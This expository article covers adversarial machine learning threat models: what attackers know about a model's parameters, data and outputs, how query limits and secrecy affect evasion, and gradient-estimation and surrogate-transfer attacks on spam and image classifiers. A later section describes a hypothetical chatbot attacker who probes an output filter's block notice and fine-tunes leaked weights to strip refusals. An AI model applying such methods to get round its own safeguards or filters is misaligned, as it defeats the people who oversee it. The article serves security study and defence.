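# What an attacker knows about an AI model, and why owners keep its parameters secret

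## Threat models and what an attacker may know

A threat model describes the goals, abilities and knowledge of the attacker that a system has to withstand. Security engineers write one before they build a defence, then judge the defence against it. The attacker's knowledge matters more than usual for artificial intelligence, because much of what there is to know about an AI model is contained in one large set of numbers, its parameters. Some developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own machines, where a thief might still get them, and let the public use the model only remotely. How much protection this secrecy gives depends on what an attacker could do with the parameters and how much they could do without them.

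### A model with three parameters

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, and its details come more from examples than from a programmer's rules. Its architecture is the fixed form of the calculation, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that fill in that form. Training sets these numbers by fitting them to the examples.

Suppose a simple spam filter counts three words in each email and has one weight for each: +3 for "prize", +2 for "click" and −2 for "meeting". It multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds the results and blocks the email if the total is above zero. An email with one "prize" and one "click" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The multiplying, adding and comparing with zero are the architecture, and the three weights are the parameters.

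Real spam filters of the 2000s had the same form but used many more words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek describe the naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time. It gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of a ratio, the chance that a spam email contains the word divided by the chance that a legitimate email does. The weight is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate email.

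A gradient is the list of rates at which a model's error or score changes as each input value or parameter changes. One more "prize" raises the filter's score by 3, one more "click" raises it by 2, and one more "meeting" lowers it by 2, so the gradient for the word counts is (3, 2, −2), the same as the list of weights. A neural network passes its input through layers of such sums and applies a nonlinear function after each, so its gradient differs from one input to the next. A computer calculates it from the parameters, layer by layer. An attacker can use the gradient to work out which parts of the input to change, in which direction, and roughly how much each small change will gain.

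An attacker who holds a model's parameters can load them into a computer, run the model and calculate gradients without ever reading the numbers. Nobody could understand a modern model by reading its parameters. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, puts the language model Llama 4 Maverick at 400 billion parameters. He also prints the six parameters of a toy network and remarks that by themselves they reveal nothing about what a model can do, which is fair if one only reads them.

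A company can also let people use a model without handing it over. In a hosted service, the company keeps the parameters on its own computers, and customers send inputs over the internet and get outputs back. Each input is called a query. A model is closed if its owner keeps the parameters secret, usually by offering it only through such a service, and open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its parameters.

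### Goal, capability and knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers of the spam filter can have different goals. An ordinary spammer only wants the filter to let spam through and gains nothing if a legitimate email lands in the junk folder, but a saboteur might want legitimate emails to land there. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes attacks that cause so many errors that the administrator switches the system off. Another attacker might want the filter's weights or the private emails used to train it.

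The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names all of these goals in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Getting spam through is an integrity violation, wrecking the service is an availability breakdown, and extracting weights or training data is a privacy compromise. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement. Here the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the model, such as a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests.

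Capability covers what the attacker can change and within what limits. The spammer can write any email they like, but it still has to sell something, so "prize" and "click" must stay in. Other fields have stricter limits. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They let the attacker add objects to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. More powerful attackers might tamper with the training data, the source code or the parameters. A threat model should also state the attacker's resource limits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, the computing power and the time that an attacker can use.

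Without such limits, a security claim is meaningless. If the attacker may do anything, including rewrite the weights, every filter fails and the claim is trivially false. If the owner never specifies the attacker, they can dismiss any successful attack as not counting. Carlini and colleagues explain this in terms of falsifiability. Some experiment must be able to prove the claim wrong, and only a threat model determines which experiments qualify. Critics must also keep to the threat model. A spammer who breaks into the mail server has done real damage, but has not refuted a claim about how well the filter classifies emails. Figures from different threat models are also not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, treats attack success rates as meaningless unless the attacker is defined.

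Designers also have reason to write the threat model early. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the history of spam as a series of late reactions. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their emails with innocent ones. In 2005 they began putting the message inside an image, where text filters could not see it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. A designer who has described the attacker in advance can at least simulate the attacker's next move before the system goes into use.

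### The same spammer, with and without the weights

If the spammer's goal and capability stay the same but they can now see the three weights, they need no experiments. The email scores 5 and each extra "meeting" subtracts 2. Since 5 divided by 2 is 2.5, three extra "meetings" are enough. They lower the score to −1, and the email goes through on the first attempt.

A spammer who cannot see the weights has to guess or probe. They can open an account with the same email provider, send themselves variations of an email and see which folder each one lands in. But the folder does not show the score. If adding "meeting" lowers the score from 5 to 3 and the email still goes to junk, the spammer cannot tell that the word helped. Lowd and Meek solved this problem by first finding an email that the filter only just blocks. Adding a single helpful word to that email gets it into the inbox, so the spammer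 can test candidate words one at a time.

They tested the attack on two real filters that they had trained on about half a million Hotmail messages, each with nearly 290,000 features, mostly words. They measured how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through. The first version of the attack used no test emails and chose words that are frequent in public text, such as news reports, but rare in spam. It needed 112 words against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter. A quick search with 3,000 to 4,300 test emails reduced these numbers to 59 and 20. A thorough search reduced them to 29 and 9, using 62,000 and 69,000 test emails respectively.

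A spammer who knew a filter's weights could find the best words to add without first sending tens of thousands of test emails. Lowd and Meek scaled each filter so that adding words with weights summing to −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was about −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, so even a fully informed spammer would have needed at least eight words against the first and at least two against the second. The true numbers may be higher, partly because some features came from message headers rather than from words a spammer could type. Whether avoiding the test emails matters depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek reckon that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable to get 10 million past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

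### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers usually sort attackers into three levels of knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues define them for NIST as follows.

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the parameters. The definition also takes in knowledge of any defences.
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to send queries, but know nothing else about how the model was made.
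- A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

The spammer with the weights is close to the white-box end, and the spammer with only a test account is close to the black-box end. A spammer who knows that the filter uses naive Bayes, but doesn't know its weights, is a grey-box attacker. These levels can overlap. Lowd and Meek point out that anyone with the exact training emails and settings of a naive Bayes filter could calculate its weights, so keeping the weights secret also requires keeping the emails or the settings secret.

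Definitions of a white-box attacker also differ. NIST classifies an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as grey-box, which describes many people who download an open-weight model. Carlini and colleagues require only complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, which is closer to how people tend to use "white-box" for open-weight models. Two reports of a "white-box" test may therefore differ on whether the attacker has the training data.

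The scheme developed in stages. In 2005, Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that earlier work had assumed the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which real attackers rarely do. A year later, Barreno and colleagues published an influential classification of attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences the training, how specific the target is, and what kind of security failure results. They discussed the attacker's knowledge separately, not as an axis, and listed as an open research question how crucial it is to keep information secret.

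Biggio and colleagues made knowledge a standard part of describing an attacker, alongside goal and capability, and tested two levels of it on PDF files. With "perfect knowledge", the attacker had the trained detector itself. Against a detector with one weight per keyword, this attacker kept adding the keyword weighted most strongly towards "legitimate" until it reached a cap, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection. With "limited knowledge", the attacker knew the type of detector but not its parameters, and had to train a stand-in on 100 sample files, using the real detector's answers as labels. Evasion was only slightly less likely than with perfect knowledge. Secrecy therefore hindered this attacker much less than Lowd and Meek's spammer, who had to send a great many emails to get around it. These detectors were small, with about 100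 keywords, so neither result settles how much secrecy protects today's models.

Biggio and Roli took the box names from related work and matched perfect knowledge with white-box, limited knowledge with grey-box and zero knowledge with black-box. They warned against taking "zero" literally. Even the spammer with only a test account knows that the filter is meant to catch spam, that it responds to words and that it learned from emails. The three levels are still used for language models, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines them in nearly the same way as NIST. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even send queries. It also reports that white-box is the most common setting for robustness tests, because it allows the strongest attacks and therefore the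 most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle.

### Knowing the parameters and changing them

Access to a model's parameters can mean seeing them, which is knowledge, or being able to alter them, which is a capability that Vassilev and colleagues call model control. An attacker can have either without the other.

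| | Cannot change the parameters | Can change the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot see them** | An ordinary user of a hosted model | A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service |
| **Can see them** | A spammer with a leaked copy of the weights, facing a filter on the provider's server | Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model |

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's parameters. Some owners sell it as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the owner's computers adjust a copy of the model without showing the customer its parameters. Even this limited access can be enough to do harm, because fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

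A spammer with a spam filter's leaked weights can calculate an email that will get past it, but editing their own copy doesn't change the filter that sorts the victims' email. Somebody who wants a language model to help with a crime, however, can use the stolen copy itself and retrain it until it stops refusing. How much a leak would matter therefore depends on the attacker's goal, which a threat model has to state first.

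Anyone who uses these ideas has to specify what the attacker knows, precisely enough that a colleague could build the same attacker and test against it. If they own the model, they must also decide what to keep secret, above all the parameters, and how much to spend on protecting it. They also have to judge claims that a defence works, starting by asking what the attackers in the test knew.

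## Writing down what the attacker knows

The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are handy but don't fully specify what an attacker knows or has. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compared the definitions in several security papers. The papers disagree, as NIST and others do, about whether a white-box attacker has the training data. They also define "black-box" inconsistently, since one black-box attacker has no substitute data to practise on, while another has trained models for the same task.

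The labels also combine what an attacker knows about the model with what the service sends back. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) treat these separately, as model knowledge and interface disclosure. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey.) They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. Explanations are extra outputs meant to show why a model gave its answer, and some of them are gradients. Suppose the provider of the three-word spam filter adds a feature that returns the gradient for any test email. Most people would still call the spammer a black-box attacker, because the weights never leave the server. But this filter's gradient is its list of weights, so one query gives the spammer every parameter.

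Larger models are harder to copy, but gradients still help. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers copied a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit.

### The list to fill in

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) needed a more exact description for a different reason. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, they study attackers who help each other, so they had to specify what one attacker has that another lacks. Their scheme overlaps a good deal with that of Oksuz and colleagues. Combining the two and adding the ability to alter the model gives a list of seven entries.

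- Architecture. The attacker may know the exact design, only the general family, or nothing.
- Parameters. The attacker may have all of them, none, or those of a close relative, such as an earlier version or the public model that the owner started from.
- Training data. Duddu and colleagues distinguish no access, similar data with no overlap, partial overlap, and the complete set.
- The defence and its settings. This covers whether the attacker knows that a defence exists, how it works, and details such as the score at which a filter blocks something.
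- What the service returns. It might be a bare label, the few highest scores, all the scores, gradients or explanations.
- Query budget. The attacker may have no queries, one, a fixed number or no limit. The author of a piece of malware may get a single attempt on the victim's machine.
- Ability to alter the model. This is a capability, but it belongs on the list because it often comes with the parameters.

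Even part of this list gives many more kinds of attacker than the usual three (black-box, grey-box and white-box). Duddu and colleagues combine black-box and grey-box access with three levels of output (label only, top scores, all scores), which makes six kinds of attacker. White-box access and no access bring the total to eight, without counting differences in data or queries.

Authors leave the entry for the defence blank more often than any other. Duddu and colleagues point out that security researchers assume an attacker knows the defence, and they call an attacker who doesn't "naïve". *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. It found that authors almost never tried an attacker who knew about the defence.

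Query budgets are hard to interpret without the entry for outputs. Oksuz and colleagues note that a single gradient can contain thousands of numbers, and a single request for an explanation can make the server run the model many times. Time matters too. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm, so a count of queries would not have reflected most of their effort.

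Explanations can also reach an attacker indirectly. A bank might send a customer a report on why it refused a loan, and someone else might intercept the report and work out the customer's private details. Limiting queries doesn't prevent this. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want a threat model to specify who sends the query, whose data it concerns and who the attacker is, since these may be three different people.

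Entries can change during an attack. Someone trying to fool a model usually throws away the answers to failed attempts, but could sell them to an accomplice who wants to copy the model. Duddu and colleagues measured how much a copy can help with a further attack, in which the attacker had to tell whether 45% or 55% of the people in a model's training photographs were male. The attacker was right 70% of the time using stand-in models trained independently, and 98% or 99% of the time using stand-ins trained on the target's answers. A threat model that allows queries should also include what the attacker could learn from them and use next.

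Timing also matters, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask who moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them, but there is no fixed set of examples to collect if attackers choose their inputs after studying the finished model. An attacker who has last year's parameters may therefore need a different entry from one who has today's.

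### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

Filling in the list requires deciding how much knowledge to assume. The oldest advice is to assume a lot. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they liked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that one should assume "the enemy knows the system being used". This advice makes sense because armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and issuing a new key is much easier than designing a new cipher.

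Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. But they allow small secrets. For example, a defence may draw fresh random numbers for each query, provided that the attacker knows how it draws them.

Kerckhoffs's principle limits what a defence may depend on, but it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. An owner can keep a model's parameters secret and still want the defence to work if they leak. It is less clear whether the parameters count as part of the system, which the attacker is assumed to know, or as the key, which stays secret.

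Researchers have answered this in different ways. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) cites the principle to support giving the attacker white-box access, which makes the parameters part of the system. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also describes a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the architecture, the defence, the training method and the kind of data used, but not the exact parameters, which is close to treating the parameters as a key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy instead add a separate key and let the attacker know the classifier and the defence algorithm.

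*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) takes a similar approach, using a key to scramble each image before it enters the model. It also proposes that any secret a defence keeps from a white-box attacker should be small, easy to replace and impossible to extract. A model's parameters meet all three criteria poorly.

A typical encryption key has 128 or 256 bits, while Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the owner has to load them onto every group of machines that answers queries. Replacing a key takes almost no effort, but replacing the parameters requires more training. Customers may then notice that the model behaves differently, and the new model may share weaknesses with the old one. (The scrambling key has a milder form of this problem, since changing it also means retraining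 the model.) Cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can work back from the output to the key. Developers design models to give useful answers, all calculated from the parameters, and an attacker who gets enough detail in those answers can sometimes recover some of the parameters.

So parameters are secret like a key, but they make a poor key. Keeping them secret may well slow attackers down, but if a defence works only while they stay secret, the owner can't quickly repair it after a leak.

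### Assuming what attackers really have

Critics of worst-case assumptions object that the attacker in many papers doesn't resemble any real one. Gilmer and colleagues looked at defences against tiny changes to images and described much of this work as the study of "toy games". They ask researchers to give at least one realistic case for each set of assumptions. One of their cases is a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who pay nothing will put up with it. A defence against only invisible changes is of little use against this pirate. The criticism is mainly about what attackers can do, but one can also ask what they would realistically know, including who would have the model's parameters and how they would have got them.

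Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who use gradients and found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then obtained data on some 9,000 pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. This evidence is limited, because an attack that made the detector confidently classify a page as harmless would not have been among these pages. The researchers write that real attackers may compute gradients, but that they cannot yet prove it.

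Their argument about feedback is stronger. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. Its response is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which action caused it. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who sent thousands of test emails and saw where each one landed, would learn much less from such a system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection software, which is not designed for outsiders to query.

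The best figures on access come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, for which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and asked them anonymously what third parties could see or do. Of the respondents, 32.8% let third parties send queries and see the outputs but gave no access to the model or training data, and 25.1% gave no access to anything. Only 4.1% reported that third parties had both the model and a way to send it inputs, which is what a white-box attack on a running system needs.

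Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that respondents allow with the number that published attacks need. The attacks in the table either fool a model (evasion) or copy it.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow it | Evasion attacks that need it | Copying attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.6% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
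| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.5% | – | – |

The other 19.1% of respondents did not answer. Most organisations allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks need a number in between. These attacks can still work on systems that allow more queries than they need. An attack that needs 100 queries, for example, could work on about 29% of the respondents' systems.

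The survey has limits for anyone writing a threat model for a chatbot. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they only worked with something like ChatGPT, and over half of the respondents' models took inputs of no more than 1,000 values. They planned to ask whether services return confidence scores, but dropped the question as too specific. The answers cover only the access respondents knew about, so they leave out undetected theft. The sample leans towards Europe and North America, and the margin of error is about six percentage points.

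### How the two sides answer each other

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that gradients are partly a convenience for the tester. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker who cannot calculate them could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. This is the same search with a less efficient way of choosing the next step, so a test with gradients can stand in for a patient attacker without them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Grosse and colleagues, who mostly want researchers to assume less, agree that a security assessment should not depend on a provider's query limit, because the provider can easily change it.

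On the other side, *A No-Defense Defense* argues that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit in network security. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They also found that of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those three included people's time.

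A clear threat model can still describe an unlikely attacker, as one set of ratings suggests. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) rates 85 papers on the security of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act by themselves. The papers averaged 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models but only 2.9 for how well they apply to the real world. These scores are matters of judgement.

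Asking what the threat model is for resolves much of the dispute. A defence that survives the best possible attack by someone who knows everything also survives equally able people who know less, but surviving an uninformed attacker doesn't show that it would survive an informed one. Anyone who claims that a defence works should therefore test it against a well-informed attacker. Someone deciding which defence to pay for first would do better to start with the most likely attackers. How bad a single success would be also matters. An email provider can tolerate a few clever spammers, but even one successful attack may be too many for the owner of a model that could help someone build a weapon. The practical solution is to fill in the list twice, once for the expected attacker and once for an attacker who has learned whatever could plausibly leak.

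### One chatbot, hosted and published

Suppose a company offers a chatbot over the internet. It has trained the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs an output filter, a second model that scores each answer for danger and blocks it if the score is too high. The attacker wants the chatbot to write malware. The table describes the attacker the company expects, first for the hosted service and then after the company publishes the chatbot's parameters but not the filter. The company and its limits are invented.

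| | Hosted chatbot | Published chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | General family only | Exact design |
| **Parameters** | None | All of the chatbot's, none of the filter's |
| **Training data** | Similar public text | Similar public text |
| **Defence and settings** | Knows that refusal training and a filter exist, but not the filter's cut-off score | Can study the refusal training directly; no filter on the attacker's own copy |
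| **What comes back** | Text, or a notice that the filter blocked it | Text, logits and gradients |
| **Query budget** | 200 a day per account, until the company closes the account | Whatever the attacker's computers can handle |
| **Ability to alter the model** | None | Full, including fine-tuning |

In the hosted case, the blocking notice is easy to overlook. It works as a label from the filter, so the attacker can reword a request and see whether the notice goes away, much as the spammer checked which folder a test email landed in. The notice also shows which of the two defences stopped the request, so the company could reveal less by using the same message for both. For the worst-case version of this column, the company should assume that the attacker knows how the filter works and its cut-off score.

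Publishing the parameters completely changes five of the seven entries and most of a sixth. The training data entry stays the same, because publishing the parameters does not publish the data. Any attacker can download the chatbot's published parameters, so the worst-case assumption that the attacker has them is also the realistic one.

If the company also keeps its hosted service running, it needs a third column. Someone who wants to get that service to produce malware can now prepare requests on their own copy of the chatbot, but still has to get the answers past a filter they cannot see. This attacker has white-box access to the chatbot but black-box access to the filter, so neither label describes the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that threat models should cover the whole system, not just the model.

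### Common errors

The most common error is to keep calling a service black-box after its outputs have become more detailed. Suppose software developers ask for the probability of every word the chatbot might have written next, and the company starts returning it. The company hasn't released any parameters and the label stays the same, but the attacker now learns far more from each query.

Another error is to protect one output and leave the others unprotected. The defence MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores so that an attacker cannot use them to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report a test in which attackers also used the model's explanations. The attackers scored between 0.87 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because MemGuard had not altered the explanations.

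The word "adaptive" also causes confusion. Many machine-learning papers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while Duddu and colleagues use it only for one who adjusts each query based on earlier answers. An attacker can fit either meaning without the other, so it is safer to state which one the test involved.

Finally, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. In the example, someone with 50 accounts can make 10,000 queries a day, and the threat model should give that figure unless the company can link the accounts.

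## Estimating what missing knowledge costs the attacker

A limit on queries protects a model only if an attack needs more queries than the limit allows. Researchers have measured how many queries attacks need most thoroughly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "stop sign". The usual attack on them uses an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, but enough that the model gives a wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular one.

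### The full price of a gradient

An attacker who has the parameters can calculate the complete gradient in one backward pass through the layers, which takes about as long as running the model once or twice more. The attacker then shifts every input value slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats the process until the model's answer changes.

An attacker without the parameters can estimate the same gradient if the service returns scores. They raise one input value a little, then lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores. For input value number i, the estimate is

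gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the image, f is the score the attacker wants to change and h is a small number. The list eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, so only the value at position i changes. This is the central-difference formula, and it would also work on the three-word spam filter if the filter showed its scores. The email with one "prize" and one "click" scores 5. It scores 8 with a second "prize" and 2 with no "prize". The formula gives (8 − 2) / 2 = 3, which is the weight of "prize".

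The formula needs two queries for each input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, so one full estimate takes 301,056 queries. An attack with 100 steps takes about 30 million queries. At an illustrative price of $1 per 1,000 queries, attacking a single image would cost about $30,000, and at ten queries a second the attack would take about 35 days. An attacker who has the parameters needs 100 backward passes, which take a few seconds on a graphics processor.

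### Estimating less of the gradient

In practice attackers need far fewer queries, because a rough gradient is good enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *ZOO* that one well-known white-box attack uses only the sign of each rate, which tells the attacker whether to make a value brighter or darker. Their own attack estimated the rates for 128 values at a time and changed only those values before moving on. For large images, it started with a coarse 32-by-32-pixel pattern of changes and stretched it over the whole picture. The pattern has 3,072 values, so even estimating the rates for all of them would take only 6,144 queries.

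Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. They added a pattern of random noise to the image, subtracted the same pattern from the original, and compared the two scores to see whether the pattern as a whole helped. Averaging over n patterns gives

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

where uⱼ is the j-th pattern and σ is the strength of the noise. A pattern that raises the score pulls the estimate towards itself, and one that lowers the score pushes it away. Ilyas and colleagues spent only 50 queries on each estimate, however many values the image had.

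They tested targeted attacks with three levels of feedback on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The last column shows the cost at the illustrative price.

| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $12 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $50 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $2,700 |

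The attack has to change when the service returns less information. Suppose the attacker wants the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog". If the service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker can't see the score for "dog" at first, so they start with a photograph of a dog and gradually change it into the photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" as the top label throughout. Ilyas and colleagues did this to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. If the service returns no scores, the attacker can add random noise to the image 50 times and count how often the label is still "dog". Each measurement then takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for most of the 54-fold rise between the last two rows.

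Judging only by the attacks known in 2018, hiding the scores looks very worthwhile for the owner. The image service Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the labels-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image there.

Later attacks often don't use a gradient. *Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change if it improves the score. Its untargeted attack on ImageNet classifiers needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, which would cost less than a dollar at the illustrative price.

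Researchers were still finding ways to reduce queries and running time in 2026. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) noticed that an untargeted attack can waste queries by drifting from one wrong class towards another without reaching either. Their method targets whichever wrong class is ahead early on. In 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, it raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points and cut the average number of iterations on ResNet-50 by 43%. It didn't help attacks that estimate gradients. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) cover 1% or 2% of the picture with plain rectangles. They report few queries and much shorter running times than comparable attacks, though the method only suits an attacker who doesn't mind if people notice the rectangles.

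Owners can try to push the required number of queries back up. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that an attack which needs more steps to converge also needs more queries, so a defence can aim to slow convergence.

### Training a surrogate

All of these methods require new queries to the target for every new image. An attacker can instead build or download a surrogate model once, then calculate gradients on it without any queries and hope that the resulting images also fool the target.

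Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on classifiers hosted by three companies. They first acted as a customer of the start-up MetaMind and uploaded images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection. MetaMind's service trained a neural network on the images in 36 hours and never showed the researchers its architecture or parameters. They then acted as an attacker who could see only the label the service gave each image.

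They built the surrogate in rounds:

1. Collect 100 to 150 images of digits that the service did not train on.
2. Ask the service to label them, and train the surrogate on the answers.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to make a shifted copy of each image, in the direction that most affects the surrogate's answer.
4. Ask the service to label the copies, add them to the collection and train again.

Each round doubled the collection, so 100 images became 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The third step matters because it concentrates queries where the answer changes. When the researchers queried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

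The surrogate classified only 81% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for MetaMind's classifier. Even so, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad, in case the public images had made the attack too easy. This surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples.

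They then attacked classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much as the spam filter does. The table shows how many of 10,000 adversarial examples each service's classifier misclassified.

| Queries to build the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
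|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refined method extends only a random sample of the images in later rounds, which cut the number of queries by more than two-thirds with little or no loss of success. Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression, but the researchers never found out what Google's used. At the illustrative price, the 800 queries used to produce all 10,000 adversarial examples cost 80 cents.

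These were easy targets by later standards. The images had only 784 grey values, the attacks were untargeted, and each value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot. Both services also misread about 8% of the unaltered digits. Chen and colleagues considered the method hard to scale to ImageNet. An attacker who wants to fool a large image classifier today can more easily download a public model and use it as the surrogate.

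### Why attacks transfer and when they fail

Two models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary often pushes it across the other's. Suppose the spammer trains a surrogate filter on their own email, and it gives "meeting" a weight of −1.6, while the real filter gives it −2. If both filters score the email at 5, the spammer will calculate that it needs four extra "meetings". Three would be enough for the real filter, so the email gets through. The surrogate doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the real filter. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes transfer between models built with different techniques, such as from a neural network to logistic regression.

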